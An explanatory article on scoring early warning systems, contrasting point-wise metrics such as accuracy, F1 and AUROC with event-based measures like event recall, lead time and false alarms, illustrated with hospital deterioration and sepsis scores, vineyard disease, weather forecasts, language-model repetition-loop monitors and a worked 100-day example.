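# Evaluating early warning systems by events caught, lead time and false alarms

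## What an early warning system produces and how it is usually scored

An early warning system monitors a stream of data and raises an alert before something harmful happens. Hospitals use such systems to find ward patients who are about to deteriorate, weather services use them to warn of storms, and growers use them to time treatment against crop disease. Researchers now build them for language models too, to catch a bad output before the model has written it. Analysts evaluate a system by comparing its alerts with what happened afterwards, in one of two broad ways. Point-wise evaluation treats each time step, whether an hour, a day or a token of text, as a separate prediction and counts how many were right. Event-based evaluation treats each occurrence of the harm as a single event and measures how many events the system warned of in time, how early the warnings came, and how many false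 alarms it raised. Most published evaluations are point-wise, and event-based measures borrow much of their vocabulary from point-wise ones.

### From data stream to response

Most early warning systems use a formula or a trained model to turn the latest data into a risk score, and raise an alert when the score is at or above a threshold. A person or another piece of software then responds to the alert. Here, an alert means one positive output at one time step, so a system that produces hourly scores and stays above its threshold for six hours raises six alerts.

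A nurse on a general hospital ward in Britain measures a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and gives each reading more points the further it is from normal. The total is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), now in its second version. Suppose the total is 2 at four in the morning. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), the nurse need only repeat the measurements every four to six hours. At eight the total is 6, above the threshold of 5 for an urgent response, so the nurse immediately informs the medical team, requests an urgent assessment and begins repeating the measurements at least hourly. Under the College's *Chart 2* (2017), a total of 7 would have required a response team that includes staff with critical care skills.

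Machine-learning scores replace the points but leave the rest of the chain mostly unchanged. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ward score with 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and nursing records. The software recalculates the score whenever a new observation enters the patient's electronic record, which happened a median of 74 times per admission in live use. The score runs from 0 to 100, with a moderate-risk threshold at 93 and a high-risk threshold at 97. In the retrospective test, only 9.0% of scores of 93 or more were followed within 24 hours by a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward, so the score should not be read as a percentage risk.

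The response to a warning can also be automatic. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that score every token as a language model writes. It focuses on repetition loops, in which the model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. If the alert comes early enough, software can stop the generation, steer it or sample a new one before the loop starts.

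Methods for choosing the threshold vary. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, base it on the decision the model supports. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. De Negri and colleagues limit false alarms by choosing the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of healthy responses in a validation set trigger an alert, and they keep that threshold fixed on new data. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, uses the 95th percentile of the scores from a run under clean conditions. The threshold and any further alerting rule, such as requiring several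 high scores in a row, make up the system's operating point. Counts of hits and misses apply only to the operating point at which they were measured.

### The standard metrics

Point-wise scoring starts by labelling every time step positive or negative. Comparing the labels with the alerts gives four counts, which form the confusion matrix.

| | Positive step | Negative step |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
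| **No alert** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The arithmetic can be illustrated with the ADNEX data, where each case is a woman rather than a time step. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, so TP = 414, FP = 164, FN = 20 and TN = 296.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all cases classified correctly | 0.79 |
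| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alerts that were right | 0.72 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | share of positives that drew an alert | 0.95 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of negatives that drew no alert | 0.64 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.82 |

Nearly half of these women had cancer. In most warning problems positives are far rarer, and accuracy is then not very informative. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six ward scores on 362,926 hospital stays. At its threshold of 5, NEWS alerted on 6.0% of observations, with a precision of 9.5% and a recall of 51.5%. These figures imply that only about 1.1% of observations were positive. NEWS was therefore about 94% accurate, while a system that never alerted would have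 been about 99% accurate. F1 is harder to inflate this way because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For NEWS, F1 is about 0.16.

Van Calster and colleagues object to F1 because it ignores true negatives, is hard to interpret and changes if the two labels are swapped. They also show how much all of these metrics depend on the threshold. ADNEX's probabilities were on average too low for the women in the test. When the researchers corrected them, more women crossed the 10% threshold, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, even though the model still ranked the women in the same order.

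Two further metrics avoid the choice of a threshold by running through all of them. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and the area under it, AUROC, has a simple reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = (positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (all positive–negative pairs)

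A score with no predictive ability gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. Analysts usually approximate the area under it, AUPRC, by average precision, which goes down the ranking from the highest score and weights the precision at each step, P, by the gain in recall, R:

average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

A score with no predictive ability has an AUPRC equal to the share of positives in the data, so an AUPRC can't be interpreted without knowing that share. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.84 for one definition of sepsis with an 8-hour horizon, and an AUPRC of 0.05 for the same definition with a 24-hour horizon. The study attributes the low precision to how rarely sepsis followed any single prediction.

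The two areas can also disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose that six days include two positive ones, and sort the days from highest score to lowest. Model 1 produces the order negative, positive, positive, negative, negative, negative. Model 2 produces positive, negative, negative, positive, negative, negative. Each model gets six of the eight positive–negative pairs in the right order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. Average precision is 0.58 for Model 1 and 0.75 for Model 2, because Model 1 put its mistake at the very top. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general relation. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and E the average over positive cases:

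AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The divisor in the second line is the share of all cases that score above t. This share is small when t is high, so false positives with the highest scores get the most weight.

Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues reject that rule and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes do the most harm in use. Van Calster and colleagues go further and advise against AUPRC for medical decisions because it leaves out true negatives. Their advice does not cover problems where true negatives have no clear definition, such as finding lesions. Event-based scoring has the same difficulty, since a quiet month contains no definite number of non-events.

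AUROC is the usual headline figure. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 33 systematic reviews of prognostic and early warning models, found that discrimination, measured by AUROC or its equivalent, was the dominant outcome, with values from about 0.54 to 0.99. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* also found that AUROC was the most common metric, and that studies reported precision and false alert rates inconsistently. In its retrospective test, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834, based on 132.9 million scores from about 1.8 million admissions. A ward patient therefore counts dozens of times, whereas each woman in the ADNEX data counted once. Neighbouring scores for one patient are far from independent, which is one reason point-wise figures can mislead.

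### Recognising, detecting and warning

The same formulas can apply to different tasks, depending on what the labels mark. Recognising a current state means judging at each time step whether the harmful condition is present. Detecting an event means raising an alert once the event has begun, preferably soon after its onset. Early warning means raising the alert before the onset, while there is still time to act.

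*Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) defines a recognition task and a warning task on the same four years of vineyard records. Let m(t) = 1 if the records mark day t as a day of mildew risk, and 0 otherwise. The marks come from fungicide treatments, so they reflect the grower's judgement of risk, not confirmed infection. In the recognition task, the label for day t is m(t). In the warning task, the label is 1 if a new event begins between day t + 3 and day t + 7, and 0 otherwise. A new event begins on the first marked day after at least five unmarked days. The warning task excludes days that are already marked, because the event has already begun.

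The two sets of labels differ a good deal, with 40 marked days but only eight events in the 2022 records. Dimitrovski and colleagues point out that a model can score well on the daily labels by repeating a state that is already active, without anticipating any change.

De Negri and colleagues separate detection from warning in a similar way, token by token. If a failure begins at token o, detection covers the tokens from o onwards, and warning covers the 256 tokens just before o. They also include classification of the finished response, where it doesn't matter when the monitor fired.

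In evaluating hospital scores, Edelson and colleagues label an observation positive if the patient dies on the ward or moves to intensive care within the following 24 hours, which they call "a commonly used end point". Because this label refers to a future event, the task is warning. But the headline metrics count each observation separately, so an alert two minutes before the transfer is as much a true positive as one 20 hours before it. An evaluation can therefore use forward-looking labels without counting events.

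### A 100-day timeline

These distinctions are easy to check by hand in a small invented example. A system produces one output a day for 100 days. An event is one occurrence of what the system should warn of, and it counts once however long it lasts. Four events occur during the 100 days, and each lasts five days. The people who receive the alerts need three days to act, and a warning more than seven days ahead is too early for them to use, so useful warnings come 3 to 7 days before an event starts.

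| Event | Onset | Days under way | Days for a useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 20 | 20–24 | 13–17 |
| 2 | day 45 | 45–49 | 38–42 |
| 3 | day 70 | 70–74 | 63–67 |
| 4 | day 95 | 95–99 | 88–92 |

The two limits match those in the vineyard study, but the idea is older. *Learning to Predict Rare Events in Event Sequences* (Weiss and Hirsh, 1998) applied such limits to predictions of failures in AT&T's telephone switches, made from the switches' alarm messages. The "warning time" is the least notice that makes a prediction useful, and the "monitoring time" is the furthest ahead that a prediction still counts as correct. These were 20 seconds and 8 hours for the switches, and are three days and seven days in the timeline. Weiss and Hirsh noted that a short warning time and a long monitoring time generally make the problem easier, but that predictions become meaningless if the monitoring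 time is too long.

Three systems run on the same 100 days, each at one fixed operating point.

| System | Days with an alert | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21–24, 46–49, 71–74, 96–99 | 16 |
| B | 14–15, 30–31, 40–41, 64–65 | 8 |
| C | 13–17, 38–42 | 10 |

Twenty of the 100 days are event days. An analyst who labels those days positive tests how well each system recognises an event that is already under way. If the analyst instead labels as positive the days when a warning would be useful, there are again 20 positive days, but none of them are event days, and the 34 alerts fall into different cells of the confusion matrix.

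## Why scoring each day separately can mislead

If the label for each day of the timeline is "an event is under way today", the three systems score as follows.

| System | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 20 | 72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0.70 | 0 |

System A looks excellent, but its first alert comes on the second day of each event, so it gives no advance warning. System B gives useful notice of three of the four events but gets an F1 of 0. It is also less accurate than a system that never alerts, which would have an accuracy of 0.80.

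### Credit for alerts after onset

These labels mark every day of an event as positive, so an alert on any of those days counts as a success, however late it comes. De Negri and colleagues describe the same fault in monitors for language models. When the task is to detect repetition loops, a rule that flags only the last token of a response that has hit its length limit gets an almost perfect AUROC, although by then it is too late to stop the loop.

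In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much late predictions can raise a model's evaluation score. They tested a model that the health-records company Epic Systems supplies to many US hospitals. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the 77,582 hospital stays in the study. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest risk estimate up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

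| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of testing or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so many of the model's apparent successes were probably patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which explains part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues counted each stay only once, so counting whole cases does not remove the credit for late alerts unless the analyst also excludes those alerts.

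### Repeated credit for one event

The obvious remedy is to change the label to "an onset comes in 3 to 7 days".

| System | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Events warned of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 20 | 64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 14 | 78 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2 |

System A now gets an F1 of 0, as it should. But C beats B on all three scores, although B warns of three events and C of only two. AUROC also ranks C above B. For a system that outputs only "alert" or "no alert", AUROC equals the average of recall and specificity, which is (0.30 + 0.975) / 2 = 0.64 for B and (0.50 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.75 for C.

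B raises a false alarm on days 30 and 31 and C raises none, so someone who especially wants to avoid false alarms could reasonably choose C. But the false alarm explains little of the gap in F1, since without it B's score would rise only to 0.46. C is ahead because it repeats each warning for five days and each day counts as a separate success, while B repeats its warnings for only two days. If B had alerted on all five useful days before each of the three events it caught, its F1 would have been 0.81, but it would have warned of no additional event, and the recipients would have had 17 alerts to deal with instead of 8.

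These scores also don't depend on which events the correct alerts precede. C's ten correct alerts cover every useful day before two events and none before the other two. Ten correct alerts spread over all four events would produce the same confusion matrix and the same F1 of 0.67. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) lists this failure to distinguish patterns of true positives among the main drawbacks of point-wise metrics. A model can therefore have low recall per time step and still alert before most events. One circulatory failure model tested in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (Yèche, Pace and colleagues, 2022) flagged 29% of the positive time steps but alerted before 83% of the events.

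Scoring each day separately also hides how many times false alarms interrupt people. B's two false-positive days were consecutive, so they interrupted the recipients once. If the days had been apart, they would have caused two interruptions, but B's score would have been the same. *DQE* (2026), a paper on evaluating time-series anomaly detectors, compares a detector with another that flags the same total amount of time but raises several scattered false alarms. Most existing metrics gave both detectors the same score.

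### Long events and neighbouring days

All four events in the timeline last five days. Suppose instead that one lasted 17 days and the other three lasted a day each, which again makes 20 event days. With "an event is under way today" as the label, a system that recognised only the long event would have a recall of 0.85, while one that recognised only the three short events would have a recall of 0.15.

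Relabelling by onset mostly fixes this, because each event then contributes the same five positive days, but patients still contribute unequal numbers of negative days. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of an updated version of the Epic model, reports that the middle half of patients at the University of Michigan had between 19 and 299 predictions each. A patient at the top of that range counts about 16 times as much as one at the bottom, so specificity per prediction mainly describes people with long stays.

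The days within one event are also nearly identical. Yèche and colleagues define a label y(t) that is 1 if an event will begin within the next h hours and 0 otherwise. Up to the event, y(t) ≤ y(t + δ) for any later time t + δ, so the label changes from 0 to 1 once and then stays there. The inputs overlap too. The model in Sadanandan's *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) makes a new prediction every hour from the previous 48 hours of measurements, so neighbouring predictions share 47 of those hours.

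Scoring each day or hour separately makes a test set look much larger than it is. Sadanandan writes that the model identified 6,193 of 23,273 "true deterioration events", but this counts each positive hour as an event. The full data set had 160,395 positive hours but only 35,891 intensive-care stays with any deterioration. Dimitrovski and colleagues make the same point about their vineyard, where the amount of independent information depends on the number of seasons, sites and events, not on the number of overlapping windows taken from the record.

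Treating days as independent can make error bars too small. System C has a recall of 0.5 over 20 positive days, but it alerts on either all or none of the useful days before an event, so it has had only four independent trials. Its standard error is therefore √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25, compared with √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11 if the 20 days were independent. For this reason, the robot-control study *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* recommends resampling whole episodes when computing confidence intervals. It also recommends keeping each episode within one part of the data. If one day of an event goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the model has in effect been trained on the answer.

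### Rare events

When events are rare, almost every time step is negative, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alerts. For example, a system that scores patients every hour with 96% specificity produces about one false alert per patient per day (24 × 0.04 = 0.96), or nearly 30 a day on a 30-bed ward.

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, apply this objection to AUROC, which medical papers often call the C-statistic. Recall, specificity and AUROC do not depend on prevalence, meaning the share of cases that are positive. Precision does:

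precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the prevalence of physiological deterioration on general wards at 0.02 per patient-day, so 1,000 patient-days include 20 with deterioration and 980 without. A score with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, a precision of 14%. Even scores far better than any in use on wards have low precision at this prevalence.

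| Recall | Specificity | True alerts per 1,000 patient-days | False alerts per 1,000 patient-days | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 20 | 39 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Between the last two rows specificity changes by three percentage points and precision doubles.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that no hospital would use because they would produce too many false alerts. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two sample scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, and at a recall of 85% its precision is about 11%, so staff must evaluate nine patients to find one who is deteriorating. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but at a recall of 70% its precision is 30%, or about three evaluations for each true case. They consider the second score more manageable. Others might accept the extra work to catch the additional 15% of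 cases, but they could not see this trade-off from AUROC alone.

As a remedy, Romero-Brufau and colleagues propose reporting recall at each usable threshold, together with precision, the number of evaluations per true case or the expected rate of alerts. They don't demand high precision. A precision below 50% would be unacceptable in most diagnostic tests, but it may be acceptable for ward alerts, because an alert may need only a brief check and a missed deterioration can be fatal.

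Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and scored each prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours. Specificity was 0.93–0.97 and AUROC 0.75–0.86, but precision was only 2–4%, with 24 to 69 alerts for every correct one. When they extended the time limit to the rest of the hospital stay, precision rose to 13–26% with the same model and thresholds. A precision figure therefore means little unless the study also gives the time limit.

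### Slightly mistimed warnings

Suppose a system warns of event 1 for five days, as C does, but on days 10–14 instead of 13–17. It makes six errors, with false positives on days 10–12 and false negatives on days 15–17. A system that never warned would make only five. The system that warned therefore has lower accuracy, even though it alerted on days 13 and 14, when there was still time to act. F1 does not have this particular fault, because the system that never warned has no true positives and scores 0.

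If a storm turns up 10 km from its predicted position, a comparison at each point on the map counts both a false alarm and a miss, as *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) explains. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Errors in timing have the same effect. Owens (2018), in *Time-window approaches to space-weather forecast metrics*, uses a month of hourly solar wind speeds with three distinct surges. The speed was above 500 km per second for 192 of the 655 hours. An example forecast reproduced all three surges, but one or two days off, so it was wrong for 233 hours about whether the speed was above that threshold. Always forecasting the month's average speed, which never predicts a surge, was wrong for only 192. Owens had adjusted the example forecast afterward to fit the observations better, so it illustrates how the scores behave but isn't evidence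 of how well anyone can forecast the solar wind.

The double penalty does more damage when developers train a model on a point-wise score. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show why for squared error. Let the true value have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. Then

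expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If ρ = 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather (σ = 1) has an expected error of 1, exactly the same as always forecasting the average (σ = 0). Halving the variation brings the error down to 0.75. Training therefore pushes a model towards weak, blurred storms whenever it is unsure where they will be. Subich and colleagues retrained the weather model GraphCast with a loss function that separates errors of strength from errors of position, and its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

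One response is to give credit for near misses. The thunderstorm study counts a hit when forecast and observed storms fall within the same neighbourhood, a window about 33 km wide. But *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) finds that two such neighbourhood scores still favour more uniform forecasts to some extent.

Early and late errors also differ in how serious they are. Guastavino, Piana and Benvenuto (2021), in *Bad and good errors*, construct four forecasts of the same 64 time steps, each with 11 true positives, 3 false negatives, 7 false positives and 43 true negatives, so every score based on the confusion matrix is identical for all four. In one forecast, most of the false positives come just before an event, while in others the alarms sound after the event is over. Guastavino and colleagues argue that a false alarm shortly before an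 event is the milder error because it still prompts the right decision. That is reasonable if the recipients can keep their precautions in place until the event arrives, but less so if they spend resources on a single response and then stand down.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC is still useful, partly because it needs no threshold, and the right threshold can differ from place to place. Wong and colleagues had to set the Epic model's threshold at 14 in one health system and 37 in another to reach the same 60% recall per hospital stay. Comparing the sites at one shared threshold would partly have measured how well that threshold suited each site. AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, which can be an advantage for a similar reason. Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept that AUROC suits most diagnostic tests, because a test's designers can't know how likely the disease will be in the patients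 doctors choose to test.

AUROC can also be more stable than scores at a single threshold. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, first on validation data and then on test data. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for AUROC and 0.53 for the best accuracy each probe could reach. But the validation ranking by AUROC was a poor guide to early warning, agreeing only weakly (0.33) with how much of the stretch just before the onset each probe flagged in the test. Ranking the probes directly by that quantity was more stable than ranking them by AUROC, with a τ of 0.94.

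The third argument is that many users want a ranking, not an alarm. Sadanandan's model has an AUROC of 0.79, and at its chosen threshold it finds 27% of the positive hours with a precision of 25%. Sadanandan presents it mainly as a continuous risk score, which can help staff decide whom to see first without a fixed threshold. AUROC is a fair measure for this use, but a doctor on a round compares patients who are in the unit at the same time, while AUROC computed from pooled hours mostly compares different patients at different times, possibly years apart. To measure how well a score sets priorities on a ward, an analyst can rank the patients present at each hour and check how near the top the deteriorating ones are.

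## Defining events, warning windows and event recall

The 100-day timeline came with a list of its four events. Most real records contain only either a label for each day or a stream of measurements, so the analyst has to build the list, then decide when an alert counts as a warning of an event and how to match alerts with events when there are several of each.

### From a daily series to a list of events

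Some records list events directly. In the telephone data, Weiss and Hirsh counted every alarm message with the code "FAILURE" as one event, which gave them about 1,200. In other fields, researchers use a rule to identify events from measurements. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2020), in *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, predicted episodes of low blood pressure in intensive care. They defined an episode as a 30-minute window in which at least 90% of the minute-by-minute readings are below 60 mmHg. A single fall in pressure can satisfy this rule many times. If a patient's pressure stays below 60 for exactly an hour, 37 overlapping windows qualify.

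A gap rule merges such repeats. With m(t) again equal to 1 on marked days and 0 on others, Dimitrovski and colleagues mark the onset of a new vineyard event with

e(t) = 1 if m(t) = 1 and m(t − 1) = m(t − 2) = … = m(t − g) = 0

and e(t) = 0 on all other days. The number g is the event-free gap, the shortest quiet stretch that separates two events. Suppose that a record marks days 10, 11, 14, 15 and 22. The number of events depends on g:

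| Gap g (days) | Onsets | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | days 10, 14 and 22 | 3 |
| 3–6 | days 10 and 22 | 2 |
| 7–9 | day 10 | 1 |

The gap also affects which alerts are correct. Suppose a system raises an alert on day 17, and useful warnings come 3 to 7 days ahead. With a five-day gap, the alert is a good warning of the event on day 22, but with a seven-day gap, no new event begins that day and the alert is a false alarm. The effect can be large in real data. The vineyard's test year has nine events with a three-day gap, eight with a five-day gap and three with a seven-day gap.

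The gap Dimitrovski and colleagues use is a practical choice, and they warn against reading it as the incubation period of mildew. A sensible way to choose a gap is to consider whether the recipients would treat a new occurrence as a new problem. Göber reasons this way about storms in *Approaches to process- and event-oriented verification of warnings*, a presentation from the German weather service. People who receive a storm warning don't care how the weather varies within one severe spell, so Göber scores the whole spell as a single event.

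### Which time steps are eligible

Analysts usually leave out time steps during an event, as in the vineyard study. Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, do the same for intensive care patients, who can have several events during one stay. To train one type of model, they split each stay into stretches from the end of one event to the onset of the next, but still give the model all the earlier measurements.

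A prediction day usually has to meet further conditions to be eligible. In the vineyard study, it needs 30 days of history and a full seven days of future labels within the same calendar year. Of the 668 recorded days in the two training years, 452 were eligible.

These exclusions can shorten the time available for a warning. Suppose again that a useful warning comes 3 to 7 days before the onset, and that the gap rule guarantees only five quiet days before each event. If the previous event ended just before those five days, the sixth and seventh days before the onset are not eligible, so the system has three days on which to warn instead of five. With a gap of three days, it might have only one. A gap of at least seven days would guarantee all five for every event, but would merge more events.

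Missing labels need their own rule, because treating a missing day as quiet can split one long event into two. Dimitrovski and colleagues fill in missing weather measurements from earlier days but never fill in missing labels. They treat e(t) as unknown unless the labels for day t and all g days before it are present. This rule is careful, but it excludes many days. With a gap of five days, one missing label makes e(t) unknown for six days, and with warnings 3 to 7 days ahead, that rules out ten prediction days. An event that starts soon after a missing day is also left out of the list of events.

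The number of false alarms can be too high when a record ends before an alert's warning window does. Statisticians call such a record right-censored. Suppose that a system predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours and raises an alert three hours before the patient leaves intensive care. Nobody observed the other nine hours, so the alert may have been right. The measure of alarm precision that Yèche and colleagues use divides by all alarms, so this alert would count against the system. That may be fair if the patient left because they had recovered well, but not if they moved to another hospital. Event recall is unaffected, because it counts only observed onsets. In the 100-day timeline, an alert in the last seven days could refer to an onset after day 100, so an analyst can't be sure that it is false.

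An event may also come too early in the record for any warning. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, required at least 72 hours of data before the event for patients who developed kidney injury, but only 12 hours for everyone else. In their intensive-care data, where the median stay was 1.6 days, this removed many patients who developed kidney injury early, so any score from this data describes only late-developing injuries. Only 4.9% of the remaining patients had kidney injury, compared with about 11% in the two general hospital groups, although more than half of intensive-care patients usually develop it.

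Weiss and Hirsh, by contrast, included failures that their system had no chance of predicting when they calculated recall. The system makes a prediction only when a new message arrives, and 37% of the failures had no message in the period when a prediction would have counted, so no method could achieve a recall above 63%. Including these failures is more useful to a buyer, who wants to know how many of all failures the system will catch, while excluding them better shows how well the method uses the data it has. Either figure is easy to misread unless the study also reports how many events had no chance of a warning.

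### Uncertain onsets

Event-based scores measure time backwards from the onset, so an error in the onset time affects all of them. The recorded onset is often when somebody noticed or treated the problem, which may differ from when it began.

Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that significant damage begins about 48 hours before the diagnosis. If so, an alert 24 hours before the recorded onset comes about a day after the damage began. The alert may still help doctors limit the harm, but it detects an existing injury earlier rather than predicting a future one.

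The vineyard's onsets are treatment dates, which can be too early or too late. A grower may spray on a fixed schedule before there is any real risk, or practical problems may delay spraying. These errors are harder to handle than a constant delay, which an analyst could correct by moving every onset by the same amount.

Even an exact rule can allow more than one onset time. In the blood pressure example, the first 30-minute window that qualifies begins three minutes before the pressure falls and ends 27 minutes after, because the rule allows three normal readings. An analyst could date the onset to the start of that window, to the first low reading, or to the moment when the rule is first satisfied. The earliest and latest of these are half an hour apart. Cerqueira and colleagues give credit only for alerts in the hour before an episode, so the choice of onset can change which alerts count.

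In the timeline, such errors can reverse the ranking of Systems B and C. With the onsets as recorded, System B warns of three events in time and System C of two. If the events really began three days earlier than recorded, B's alerts before event 2 would have come too late, and each system would have warned of two events in time. If they began four days earlier, B would have warned of none in time, while C would still have warned of two because it starts alerting earlier. An analyst who doubts the recorded onsets can repeat the scoring with shifted dates and check whether the ranking changes.

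### The warning window

The warning window is the stretch of time before an onset in which an alert earns credit. Its limits are the two times that Weiss and Hirsh introduced: the warning time W, which is the minimum lead for a useful alert, and the monitoring time M, the furthest ahead that an alert still counts. If event i begins at time dᵢ, then

warning window of event i = [dᵢ − M, dᵢ − W]

In the timeline, W is three days and M is seven days.

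W should be based on how long it takes to respond to the warning, for example to fetch a doctor, spray a field or shut down a machine. Setting it too low makes a system look better than it is. When Weiss and Hirsh varied W between one second and 30 minutes, they found failures much easier to predict with a short warning time, probably because the most informative messages arrive just before the failure.

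Many studies nevertheless set W close to zero. Yèche and colleagues give credit for any alarm up to the last time step before onset, which is five minutes before it in their circulatory failure data. Cerqueira and colleagues say doctors need 60 minutes' notice, and they train their models to predict low blood pressure at least that far ahead. But when they score the models, they accept any alarm in the 60 minutes before the episode. Their event recall therefore includes alarms that give doctors less than 60 minutes' notice.

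The choice of M depends on how long the recipients can stay prepared. Nurses might watch a patient closely for a day, but hardly for a month. A longer M usually raises event recall, partly because an event is more likely to fall within a longer window by chance. But it doesn't always make the learning problem easier. In the telephone data, predictions improved a great deal when Weiss and Hirsh extended M from one hour to eight, but not when they extended it to a day. They suspected that the longer period led their learning method to pick up spurious patterns.

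### Event recall

Event recall is the share of events that the system warned of in time:

event recall = (events with at least one alert in their warning window) / (all events)

The table lists the alerts that fall inside each warning window of the timeline.

| System | Event 1 (window 13–17) | Event 2 (window 38–42) | Event 3 (window 63–67) | Event 4 (window 88–92) | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
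| A | none | none | none | none | 0 of 4 |
| B | days 14–15 | days 40–41 | days 64–65 | none | 3 of 4 |
| C | days 13–17 | days 38–42 | none | none | 2 of 4 |

B now ranks first, although C had the higher accuracy, F1 and AUROC when the analyst scored each day separately. C's extra alerts no longer raise its score, because one alert in the window is enough to catch an event.

The formula also leaves out what the system does after its first correct alert. Weiss and Hirsh count an event as predicted even if the system later reverses its prediction. B stops alerting on day 42, three days before event 2 begins. Recipients who took the silence as an all-clear would have stood down too early, but event 2 still counts as predicted. For a system whose users watch a live display, an analyst might require that the alert is still active at the minimum lead, which is day 42 for this event. B would then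 miss all three events, while C would still catch the same two as before.

Yèche and colleagues credit event recall to Tomašev and colleagues (2019), although Weiss and Hirsh had used the same count 21 years earlier. Tomašev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 adult patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The network updated its prediction every six hours during a hospital stay. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, the AUROC for predicting an injury within 48 hours was 0.921. Counted by event, the network predicted 55.8% of all episodes of kidney injury in hospital, and 90.2% of those after which the patient needed dialysis.

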